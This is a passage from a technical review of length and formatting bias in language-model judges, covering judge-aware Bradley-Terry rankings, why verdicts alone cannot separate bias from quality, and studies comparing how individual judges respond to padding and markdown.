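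All the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated, so the example in which a language model favours longer answers more than Florence does isn't evidence about real judges. In the test of generosity, the hierarchical regression fitted no better than a simpler one, as Dubois and colleagues expected, because they had simulated the scores without any hierarchical structure. They provide working code for all the regressions in HiBayES, an open-source package for this kind of analysis.

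A common convention treats an effect as negligible if the whole interval around its estimate lies between −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds. Showing that the difference between two judges' length coefficients is negligible takes about 950 verdicts from each judge, even if the estimated difference is exactly zero. With fewer verdicts, failing to find a difference is no reason to give both judges the same correction.

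### Ranking models with judge-specific terms

Several papers in 2026 added terms for individual judges to the Bradley-Terry model and fitted them to real verdicts. Most of these terms describe how reliable a judge is. In Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, each judge has a sensitivity $a_j$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j(\beta_A - \beta_B).$$

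A judge whose sensitivity $a_j$ is near zero picks almost at random, while one with a large $a_j$ usually picks the stronger model even when the two models are close in strength. The regression estimates the judges' sensitivities and the models' strengths together, without human labels, and gives less sensitive judges less influence on the ranking.

Xu and colleagues had ten language models judge conversations from Chatbot Arena and compared the resulting ranking of 20 models with the ranking from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.970 when all judges were assumed to be equally sensitive and 0.996 when each judge's sensitivity was estimated separately. In another test, they combined six weaker judges with two stronger ones. Estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.05 to 3.5, and using separate sensitivities raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. This second result is weaker evidence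 because the comparison ranking came from their own method, applied to the full data.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use nearly the same equation for a panel of judges, which they call an LLM jury. They divide the difference in strength by a number $\sigma_j$, which is larger for less reliable judges. They fit the model to each judge's probability that one text is better than the other, rather than to its choices alone. The items compared are individual texts, such as 16 machine-written summaries of the same news article, rather than the models that wrote them. The method beat simple averaging. Judges with higher estimated reliability also tended to contradict themselves less often by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A variant with a separate $\sigma_j$ for each aspect of quality, such as coherence, was often unnecessary.

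Neither model has a style term, and sensitivity can't replace one. It rescales how strongly a judge responds to the shared ranking, which is different from how correct the judge is. If most of a panel favours long answers, wordy models will rise in the shared ranking, and the judges that favour length most may then get the highest sensitivities. Weighting by sensitivity would make that problem worse. Xu and colleagues try a version in which sensitivity depends on the length of the question rather than the answer, so it only changes how sharply a judge separates models on long prompts.

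Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, let judges differ in taste as well:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j(\beta_A - \beta_B) + U_j\cdot(V_A - V_B).$$

Here $V_A$ lists a model's positions on a few hidden dimensions, and $U_j$ lists how much judge $j$ likes each of them. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding expert and two general-purpose judges, who compare a terse, correct answer with a polished one that has a fatal bug. The expert prefers the terse answer and the other two prefer the polished one, so the pooled probability that the terse answer wins is only 0.31. No set of positive sensitivities can reproduce this disagreement, because rescaling a ranking never reverses it. Yu and colleagues report that, on four real datasets, their model predicts held-out verdicts better than models that pool the judges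 or let only their sensitivities differ.

One of the hidden dimensions could be wordiness, but it would be a poor replacement for a style coefficient. Each model has a single position on that dimension, so the equation can't account for a model writing a long answer to one question and a short one to the next. The judges' tastes on every dimension must also average to zero. A preference for length that all the judges share would therefore stay in the shared ranking, whereas pooled style control would remove it.

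*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a correction that differs by judge. It fits a regression to verdicts from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, with terms for the answers' length, their order, and whether the judge and the model being judged came from the same company. The tendency to favour one position varies between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.337 in log-odds. But the regression uses a single length coefficient for all judges, estimated at 0.163 with an interval from 0.058 to 0.268.

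| Model | What differs by judge | Style coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Sensitivity to strength | None |
| Qian and colleagues | Reliability, optionally by aspect | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Sensitivity and hidden tastes | None |
| Katoch and colleagues | Position bias, favouring own company | One for all judges |
| Dubois and colleagues | Generosity, length coefficient | One per judge, simulated data only |

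The natural next step is to combine the two kinds of term:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j(\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma_j z .$$

The ratio $\gamma_j/a_j$ measures how many units of strength one unit of length is worth with judge $j$. Two judges may both have a length coefficient $\gamma_j$ of 0.2, but if their sensitivities $a_j$ are 1 and 0.5, a unit of length is worth 0.2 units of strength with the first and 0.4 with the second. A regression that leaves out $a_j$ would treat these judges as the same.

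### Style coefficients by judge on real verdicts

No published ranking seems to fit a partially pooled style coefficient for each judge to real verdicts. Part of the reason may be that the theory for such models is still undeveloped. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers regressions with one set of coefficients for all judges but leaves out effects that differ by judge, on the grounds that the statistical foundations remain "largely open."

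The closest work is *JudgeProfile*. Cao and colleagues asked each judge which answer was better and, in separate calls, which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including verbosity, clarity and correctness. They then fitted a logistic regression for each judge to predict its overall choices from its own attribute judgments.

The resulting weights are stable within a judge but differ between judges. When the researchers split a judge's data in half, the reliability of its weights was between 0.91 and 0.99. Weights from different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. To test whether this was because the judges perceived the answers differently, the researchers also fitted all of them to one common set of attribute judgments. The correlation was then 0.575, and the predictions were about as accurate as before. The judges therefore differ mostly in how much weight they give each attribute.

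This is good evidence that judge-specific weights exist and can be estimated from enough verdicts. It doesn't directly measure the spread $t$ of length coefficients, since the 0.61 covers all 87 attributes together and verbosity could vary more or less than the rest. Perceived verbosity also differs from token count. But the regression includes correctness, which ordinary style control lacks, so it might separate length from content. That depends on whether length influences the judge's opinion of correctness, which is one reason to doubt that verdicts alone can identify the bias.

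Partial pooling has worked on real data for other biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) fits a separate self-preference effect for each of ten model judges, with the effects drawn from a common distribution. The spread between judges was 0.41 to 0.63, which is large compared with the average effect. The same method could be applied to length using the verdicts in *JudgeProfile*, if token counts and the identities of the models that wrote the answers were added. With 21 judges, the standard error on the spread between judges, $t$, would be about 16% of $t$.

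A smaller study can easily be inconclusive. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) tests whether longer answers increase disagreement by different amounts in panels of small and large model judges. It measures disagreement, not a preference for length. The odds ratio for the difference was 1.11, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.51, which is compatible with no difference and with quite a large one.

### What the extra coefficients cost

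Estimating a bias that isn't there makes a ranking worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests this with a simulated judge that has no bias. Ordinary Bradley-Terry found 86% of the top models, while a version that also estimated bias coefficients found 79%, even though it pulled those coefficients towards zero. Giving each judge its own coefficient should do less harm when there are many judges and the estimated spread among their coefficients is near zero, because the fit is then almost the same as the pooled one, but some loss will remain in small samples.

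The spread may well be near zero in some settings. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 model judges had a verbosity bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) offers similar evidence from human annotators, who judged whether one sentence follows from another. Allowing for each annotator's use of the response scale improved the model's predictions, but letting annotators respond differently to the content of the sentences did not improve them further.

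Estimating many separate coefficients also produces some differences by chance. Ten judges make 45 pairs, and if all ten had the same length coefficient, about two pairs would still differ at the 5% level. Zilinskas and colleagues allow for this by applying a stricter test to each group of interactions between formatting and other features. Partial pooling also gives some protection, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the mean, especially those with the least data.

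Even real differences in bias may not affect the result. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses a model judge to rank items on many features, and the judge's preference for one position differs significantly from feature to feature. Replacing the single position coefficient with one for each feature changed the scores by a median of only 1% of their range, because each item appeared in each position almost equally often and the bias cancelled whatever its size. Researchers can balance position by swapping the answers, but they can't balance length this way because the length of an answer depends on the model that writes it.

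## The case against estimating the correction from verdicts

A style coefficient combines a judge's bias with any extra quality that comes with length. Critics of both pooled and judge-specific corrections argue that verdicts can't separate the two without an assumption about quality. Fitting eighty coefficients instead of one then means making that assumption eighty times. These critics would rather change what the judge reads or get evidence about quality from another source.

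### Why more verdicts don't help

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, from July 2026, sets out the objection for rankings of individual answers, such as the best five out of thirty. Each answer $i$ has its own quality $\theta_i$ and a fixed style $x_i$, which is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. If the judge sees A first, the log-odds of choosing it are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_A - \theta_B + b\,(x_A - x_B) + \kappa ,$$

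where $b$ is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers and $\kappa$ its preference for the first answer shown.

Now take any number $\delta$, add $\delta x_i$ to the quality of every answer, and subtract $\delta$ from $b$. The log-odds become

$$(\theta_A + \delta x_A) - (\theta_B + \delta x_B) + (b-\delta)(x_A - x_B) + \kappa .$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, so every prediction stays the same. For example, suppose a judge with no position preference picks an elaborate answer over a terse one 73% of the time (a log-odds of 1). The two answers could be equally good with $b = 1$, or the elaborate one could be one unit better with $b = 0$, or two units better with a judge that dislikes elaboration ($b = -1$). Verdicts determine only the apparent quality $\phi_i = \theta_i + b x_i$, up to a constant.

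Position is an exception because a judge can read the same pair of answers in both orders. Swapping the answers reverses the differences in quality and style but does not change $\kappa$, so comparing the two verdicts reveals $\kappa$.

A Bayesian regression still returns a value for $b$, because it starts from a prior, a distribution assumed before seeing any data. With priors centred on zero for both quality and bias, the estimate is

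$$\hat b = \frac{\lambda N\operatorname{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N \operatorname{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $\lambda$ the precision of the prior on quality and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the prior on bias. In the paper's main setting, $N=30$, $\lambda = 1$ and $1/\tau^2 = 0.1$, and about half the answers are elaborate. The denominator is then 7.5 + 0.1, so the prior on bias shrinks the estimate by only about 1%. The prior on quality matters far more, because it gives elaborate and terse answers the same expected quality. The estimate is therefore close to the slope of apparent quality on style, which equals $b$ only if elaborate answers are no better on average. Learning $\tau$ from the data doesn't remove this dependence.

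The paper confirms the algebra on real verdicts by fixing $b$ at different values, refitting everything else and comparing how well each version fits. A drop of about 2 nats in log-likelihood, the measure of fit, would normally rule a value out at the 5% level. In 48 sets of verdicts from four judges, moving $b$ by up to one unit lowered the log-likelihood by 0.0000 nats. The largest sets had 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest, but were no more informative about $b$.

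Whether the correction helps depends on the data. In the paper's benchmark, each answer is a list of six true or false statements about the Moon. Its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, and elaboration adds a content-free clause to each statement. When elaboration was assigned almost independently of quality, the correction added 0.20 to 0.32 to the share of the best five answers recovered, across five inexpensive judges. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tend to be better, and the same correction lowered the share recovered from 0.52 to 0.43.

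In simulations, the benefit of correcting fell steadily as the correlation between quality and style rose. It turned negative at a correlation of 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers. An analyst would need to know this correlation before deciding whether to correct, but can't get it from verdicts.

### The assumption behind arena rankings

Arena's regression avoids the exact cancellation because it gives each model one strength across many answers of different lengths. Adding $\delta x_i$ to quality would require that strength to change from one answer to the next, which the regression doesn't allow, so the data determine the style coefficient.

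That coefficient is still roughly the sum $b + c$ from the first section, so it equals the bias only if $c$ is zero. This requires that when a model's answer is unusually long compared with its rival's, it is no better than usual compared with its rival's. This assumption is weaker than the one behind the Bayesian estimate because it allows better models to write longer answers on average.

### Several judges of the same answers

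If several judges read the same pairs, the content is the same for all of them, so their verdicts should at least show how their biases differ. How much they show follows from the same algebra. What follows is a derivation, not a published result, since *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* fits its fifteen judges one at a time. Suppose the judges share one notion of quality, and judge $j$ has sensitivity $a_j$ to it, as in the judge-aware ranking models described earlier:

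$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j(\theta_A - \theta_B) + b_j(x_A - x_B) + \kappa_j .$$

Adding $\delta x_i$ to every quality now changes judge $j$'s log-odds by $a_j\delta(x_A - x_B)$. Replacing $b_j$ with $b_j - a_j\delta$ cancels the change.

If all judges are equally sensitive, with $a_j = 1$, every bias moves by the same $\delta$. The differences $b_j - b_k$ stay fixed, so verdicts identify them but not the biases' common level. With partial pooling, verdicts from enough judges would determine the spread $t$ but not the mean $m$.

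If sensitivities differ, the biases change by different amounts, and only differences between judges in the ratio $b_j/a_j$ stay fixed. Suppose one judge has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and another has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the biases become 0 and 0.15. The first judge's bias was the larger of the two and is now the smaller, but every predicted verdict is the same. The ratios go from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0 and 0.3, so their difference is 0.3 both times.

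To see that verdicts do identify this difference, write each judge's apparent quality as $\phi_j = a_j\theta + b_jx$. Then

$$\phi_2 = \frac{a_2}{a_1}\,\phi_1 + a_2\left(\frac{b_2}{a_2} - \frac{b_1}{a_1}\right)x .$$

Regressing how good the answers appear to the second judge on how good they appear to the first, and on style, gives the judges' relative sensitivity and then the difference between their ratios. The units are set by fixing one judge's sensitivity at 1. This works as long as answers of the same style vary in quality.

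Different question types have different answers, so each type has its own free $\delta$. If the judges are equally sensitive and all read the same pairs, we can use their verdicts to estimate how their biases differ within coding or within creative writing, but not whether a judge is more biased on coding than on creative writing. The opposite associations for code blocks in the Compar:IA votes could therefore reflect how useful code blocks are in each kind of answer.

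All of this requires a shared notion of quality. If one judge rightly wants thorough answers and another rightly wants brief ones, the difference in their coefficients is real but isn't a difference in bias.

The results in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* agree with the derivation. The paper recommends comparing its coefficients only relative to one another, because the judges share the same pools of answers, the same prior and the same measure of style. But when each judge has its own fit, the estimate for judge $j$ is about $b_j + a_js$, where $s$ is the slope of quality on style. The difference between two estimates is $(b_j - b_k) + (a_j - a_k)s$. The second term is small in the Moon pools, where quality and elaboration are almost unrelated. On SummEval, it could make two judges appear to have different biases when they differ only in their sensitivity to quality.

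In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for judges that favour their own model family. If all models and judges belong to two companies' model families, a change in the models' scores can be offset exactly by changing each judge's preference for its own family. The offset is proportional to the judge's sensitivity, as it is for length above. A judge from a third family makes it possible to separate the models' scores from favouritism, because it has no models from its own family to favour. The equivalent for length would be a judge known to be indifferent to it, but we can't identify that judge from verdicts alone.

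*OSCAR* also fits a sensitivity and a length coefficient for each judge, and one score for each candidate model, to 65,208 real verdicts. It uses the combined equation proposed in the previous section, but its penalty pulls coefficients towards zero instead of towards a group mean. On the Chatbot Arena data, a model that already allowed for position made slightly better predictions when length and family terms were added. But better predictions don't show that the model has separated quality from bias correctly, since different splits can predict equally well. Liu and colleagues make the same point about their penalty, which selects one of these splits without adding information.

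Their main result gives another reason to compare ratios instead of raw coefficients. Leaving position out of the regression lowers a judge's estimated sensitivity, even when each pair appears in both orders. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, its estimated sensitivity in close contests falls to about 36% of the true value. By the same algebra, its length coefficient should shrink by about the same factor, so the ratio of the two should stay roughly the same.

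### Biases that judges share

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to remove judges' shared biases without human labels. Averaging a panel's scores reduces independent errors, but it doesn't help if the whole panel favours long answers. The method looks for hidden factors behind the correlations between judges' scores and treats one as quality and the others as shared biases.

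The main version starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of judges is related after controlling for the other judges' scores. It splits this matrix into direct links between particular judges and a few factors that affect many of them. It treats the strongest factor as quality, assuming that quality causes more shared variation than any bias. A second version, for discrete quality and binary verdicts, sorts the judges into three groups whose errors are independent given quality and the bias, and uses the three-way correlations between groups.

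*CARE* proves that the main version of its method can recover the factors, but only under conditions that rule out the hardest case. The factors must be independent, which fails if longer answers tend to be better. The judges' responses to the factors must also be orthogonal. For judges who are equally sensitive to quality and equally noisy, this means their length biases sum to zero, so some judges must penalize length as much as others reward it. A preference that every judge shares equally would end up in the quality factor, as the derivation above predicts. When quality may not be the strongest factor, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the quality factor.

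The method can still improve a panel's accuracy. With 11 to 20 small judges, *CARE* reduced the error on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers, by 26.8% compared with majority voting, but by only about 9% compared with simple averaging. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, it raised accuracy from 55.1% with simple averaging to 58.0%. One of its two versions was the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference datasets, but a user would have to know which version to choose. On one dataset, the main version was 54.3% accurate, compared with 63.4% for simple averaging.

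Some of the discarded factors seem related to style. In a dataset of peer reviews, one factor had a 0.49 correlation with length. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that length causes the factor, and the correlation can't show whether removing it also removes useful content.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that longer answers win largely because they contain more information. They split an answer's quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the answer. They measure information mass statistically, as the answer's conditional entropy given the question, and find that it rises with word count.

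To test the split, they changed GPT-4's answers and had GPT-4 compare them with the originals. Repeating an answer three times added length without information, and the repeated version won less than half the time. Answers full of irrelevant detail also lost, while detailed answers without this defect won more often than concise ones. GPT-4 therefore doesn't reward every kind of extra length. But the experiments don't show that GPT-4 gives extra information the right weight, because entropy doesn't measure whether a reader needed the information.

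Hu and colleagues use the account to criticise AlpacaEval's length correction. They asked GPT-4 for concise answers, detailed answers, and answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length band, such as 200 to 400 words. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Prompt | People | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | GPT-4 judge, matched length |
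|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled rates differ by up to 24 points from the human rates in the first column, which Hu and colleagues take as a failure of the correction. But length control is supposed to estimate what would happen at equal length, so people's choices at matched length are a fairer standard. By that standard, the errors are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The 9.5-point error is still serious, because the correction rates answers to the third prompt as equal to the originals, while people preferred the third prompt's answers even at similar lengths.

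Matching lengths also changes how much a training method seems to help. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training made answers longer and raised win rates. In log-odds, the gains were between a third and nearly a half smaller with length-matched references than with AlpacaEval's. Some of the original gain was therefore associated with longer answers, though this comparison doesn't show whether the extra text was useful. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing a reference to a required length can also change its quality.

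### Changing what the judge reads

Formatting is the easiest style difference to remove. A program can strip headings, bold type and list markers from both answers without changing the words. In *Judging the Judges*, two people compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. They chose markdown 57% of the time, which is too close to even to show a preference in so small a sample. Four of the five model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Stripping formatting would remove a strong influence on those judges with little apparent harm to human readers, although some tables and code would become harder to follow.

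Length is harder to normalise because someone has to rewrite the answer, and the judge's errors may have another cause. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student solutions in a standard format while trying to preserve their reasoning. The model judge had marked all of them at least two points away from the correct grade, and 88.9% were still that far off after the rewrite. Style explains few of these errors, perhaps fewer than the improvement suggests, because some extreme errors would shrink on a second marking even without the rewrite.

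*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) has a useful design for checking whether normalisation destroys content. It gives a language model complaints to decide, in versions with stronger and weaker facts, and then rewrites each version in a plain, formal or simple style. If the gap between decisions on strong and weak facts shrinks after rewriting, normalisation has made the model less sensitive to the facts. The same test would work for pairs of answers, with a factual error added to one.

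Randomising style avoids having to choose one standard format. An arena could randomly show or hide each answer's formatting. Formatting would then be unrelated to content by design, so the regression could estimate its effect without assuming this. Li and colleagues named randomised trials of length and markdown as future work when they introduced style control. Randomly telling models to write more would isolate the effect of length less well, because the instruction also changes the content of their answers. The trial would measure the effect of the instruction, including any information it adds.

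Controlled pairs get closer to isolating length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* gives each set of statements a terse and an elaborate version and requires both to have the same quality, $\theta$. When a judge compares the two, quality cancels, and the log-odds depend only on $b$ and position. With 40 sets of statements, moving $b$ by up to one unit worsened the fit by as much as 172.7 nats. When the same analysis gave each version its own quality, moving $b$ did not change the fit.

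The data identify $b$ here because the design assumes that elaboration does not change quality. That is plausible for clauses that add no content, but the result may not apply to answers lengthened in other ways. In the same paper, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version in every pair with equal content, but obvious filler counted against an answer.

Researchers who would rather not rewrite anything can collect a few trusted labels instead. The paper proposes fitting the verdicts with and without the correction, and keeping the correction only if the corrected fit agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more labels, the rule never kept the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality, in 6,000 trials for each number of labels. The trials reused only 60 pools, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule is also conservative.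 Even with 40 labels, it kept the correction in only 59% of the trials where length was irrelevant to quality.

### When rewriting changes the content

The main objection to controlled pairs is that a rewriter may change more than style. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2024) show this for reward models, which score answers during language model training. They asked GPT-4o to change whether a film review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone comparing the original with the rewrite would attribute the two-point rise to the first letter.

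To correct for this, they have GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites. Both versions of the film review now have correct spelling and score −5.6, so the apparent effect disappears. The method is unbiased if unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute.

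Changing the length may violate the first condition, because shortening tends to drop facts and lengthening tends to add them. Rewriting twice helps when the original is long, because the shortened version and its re-expansion both lack the facts the first rewrite dropped. It doesn't help if the second rewrite invents new material. Checking that both versions make the same claims would address the problem more directly.

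Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than a comparison of average scores for long and short answers suggested. They conclude that the apparent length bias may be mostly an artefact of the simpler comparison. This supports the critics' suspicion that much of the effect attributed to length is due to content. The result doesn't show how large the error in style control is, because the simpler comparison didn't account for which model wrote each answer, and a reward model scoring one answer may behave differently from a judge choosing between two.

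## How much the effect differs between judge models and between people

The clearest way to compare judges is to give them all the same pairs of answers, in which the longer answer should be no better. In *Judging the Judges*, independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik tested five language models this way between April and June 2025. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote short answers to 50 questions and then padded them without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the padded ones 178. Each judge could pick either version or declare a tie. Each judge's score was the share of pairs where it chose the longer version minus the share where it chose the shorter one. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer version.

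Soumik made two further sets of pairs. The first set had 25 pairs, each matching a thorough answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut to about 182, so the longer one really was more complete. The second set had 50 pairs, each with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and each judge read every pair in both orders. The last two columns of the table give results for the basic prompt.

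| Judge | Padding, basic prompt | Padding, step-by-step prompt | Padding, combined prompt | Complete answer chosen over truncated one | Markdown over prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% | +0.10 |
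| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% | +0.68 |

If there were no ties, Llama's +0.44 would mean choosing the padded answer 72% of the time, and Claude's −0.12 would mean 44%. The truncated pairs show that Claude and GPT-4o favor longer answers when the extra text adds content. Llama, which favored padded answers most, chose the complete answer least often (22 times out of 25), so it isn't simply picking the longer text.

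Each padding score rests on 50 verdicts, so its 95% interval extends about 0.27 either way. The scores for Claude and GPT-4o are compatible with no preference, and these data don't establish that any judge dislikes padding. But the five scores differ by more than chance would usually produce. If we treat every verdict as decisive, a standard test of whether all five judges share one preference gives a p-value of about 0.01. After subtracting sampling error, the standard deviation between judges is about 0.4 in log-odds for padding of this size. On a scale like Arena's, where one unit is a standard deviation of the length ratio, this spread would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per unit. The spread of $t = 0.2$ in the earlier examples of partial pooling is therefore plausible for model judges, although five judges are too few to estimate it precisely.

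In 16 of the 50 pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik counted votes for whichever text was longer, so in those pairs a vote for the unpadded original counted as a preference for length. The longer text also came first in 34 pairs and second in 16, so a preference for the first answer would inflate the score. Showing each pair in both orders changed the scores by up to 0.16.

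The paper's main claims include a preference for shorter answers in all five models, but its results table shows a preference for longer answers in three of them. The claim probably comes from an earlier version of the analysis, which scored the position of the winning answer instead of its length.

### The same model with a different prompt

Changing the prompt moved some padding scores by about half the gap between the two most different models. The combined prompt in Soumik's experiment asks for step-by-step reasoning and for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The model judges each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Under this prompt, Claude's score rose from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. All five judges then favoured the longer version, and the differences between them were no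 longer clearly larger than chance would produce.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning without a rubric produced most of the shift seen with the rubric, so having to score completeness, which may lead a judge to reward length, is probably not the main cause. Ties may be part of the explanation. On MT-Bench questions, Claude declared a tie 24% of the time with the basic prompt and 4% of the time with the step-by-step one. A judge that stops declaring ties has to choose between equally good answers, and it may choose by length. With 50 pairs, neither Claude's shift nor GPT-4o's is convincing on its own, but four of the five scores rose under each of the longer prompts, which makes a real effect more likely.

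The combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, so Claude was a worse judge under the basic prompt even though padding didn't affect its verdicts there. A length coefficient estimated with one prompt may give the wrong corrections for the same model with another prompt.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's preference for markdown from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60, while their preference for length rose or stayed the same. Across models, a judge's length coefficient is also a poor predictor of its formatting coefficient. Claude, for example, strongly favours markdown but is neutral or slightly negative about padding.

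The judges differ more on markdown than on length. Their markdown preferences, in log-odds, range from 0.2 for GPT-4o to 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures compare full markdown with none, a larger contrast than most pairs in an arena would have. They are also averages, and the preferences differ greatly between topics.

### Older judges and opposite preferences

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported one of the first tests of whether judge models prefer longer answers, and found wide differences between them. GPT-4 rephrased the numbered lists in 23 answers without adding information, and each new list was inserted before the original, so an answer with five points then had ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the repetitive version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two. All three judges correctly declared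 a tie when the answers were identical, so Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 weren't choosing at random.

A developer's earlier models seem to be a poor guide to how its later ones respond to padding. Claude-v1 favored answers padded with repetition nearly every time, while two years later Claude Sonnet 4 had no clear preference for padding. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different kinds of padding.

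*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models can have opposite formatting preferences. For each feature, the study took answers that had it, removed it, and asked seven models to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo was a general-purpose model acting as a judge. The other six were smaller open models that developers had trained on preference data, and several of these score one answer at a time. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win.

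| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 |
| Average | 84.9 | 73.0 | 54.1 | 56.5 |

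Sampling error is at most about 7 points either way, so most of these differences are real. Emoji hardly affect ArmoRM's judgments but do affect those of every other model. A pooled coefficient would hide this, because the average for emoji is close to 50%. The average for bold type describes six models reasonably well, but the effect on Zephyr is in the opposite direction.

Zhang and colleagues also found a likely reason for these differences. A model they trained on preference data without any lists chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of such pairs for bold type raised how often the model chose the bold version from 57.5% to 88%. Two developers with nearly identical training data could therefore end up with judges that favor lists and bold type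 to quite different degrees.

Training meant to remove bias can also leave some of it in place. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to correct several known biases, has a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

These models are old. Removing a list can also make an answer harder to follow, so an unbiased judge might not score 50%. This matters less for emoji, where the models disagree most.

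### An audit that found almost no effect of length

A much larger comparison seems to contradict the padding results. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran 21 judges on 2,391 MT-Bench pairs, showing each pair in both orders. They correlated the difference in the answers' lengths with each judge's verdicts, and the largest of the 21 correlations was 0.0103.

The 21 include all five of Soumik's judges:

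| Judge | Preference for padding, basic prompt | Correlation of length and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Claude had the lowest padding score and the highest correlation of the five. The correlations are too small for their order to mean anything, but they still need explaining.

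The results may differ partly because the methods measure different things. Padded pairs show how a judge responds to one kind of extra length when the content is the same. With 50 pairs, only preferences of about 0.4 or more can be reliably detected. The correlation covers ordinary answers, and with 2,391 pairs, a value of about 0.06 could be reliably detected. But it doesn't separate length from quality or account for which model wrote each answer. A judge that likes length could have a correlation of zero if the longer MT-Bench answers were worse, or if it preferred longer answers on some questions and shorter ones on others.

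Opposite effects like these could cancel for one judge, but they are unlikely to cancel for 21 different ones. If longer answers were worse by just enough to offset Llama's preference for length, Claude's correlation should be clearly negative. Quality mattering far more than length isn't a sufficient explanation either, because if Llama favored ordinary extra length as much as it favored padding, its correlation would still be between 0.1 and 0.2.

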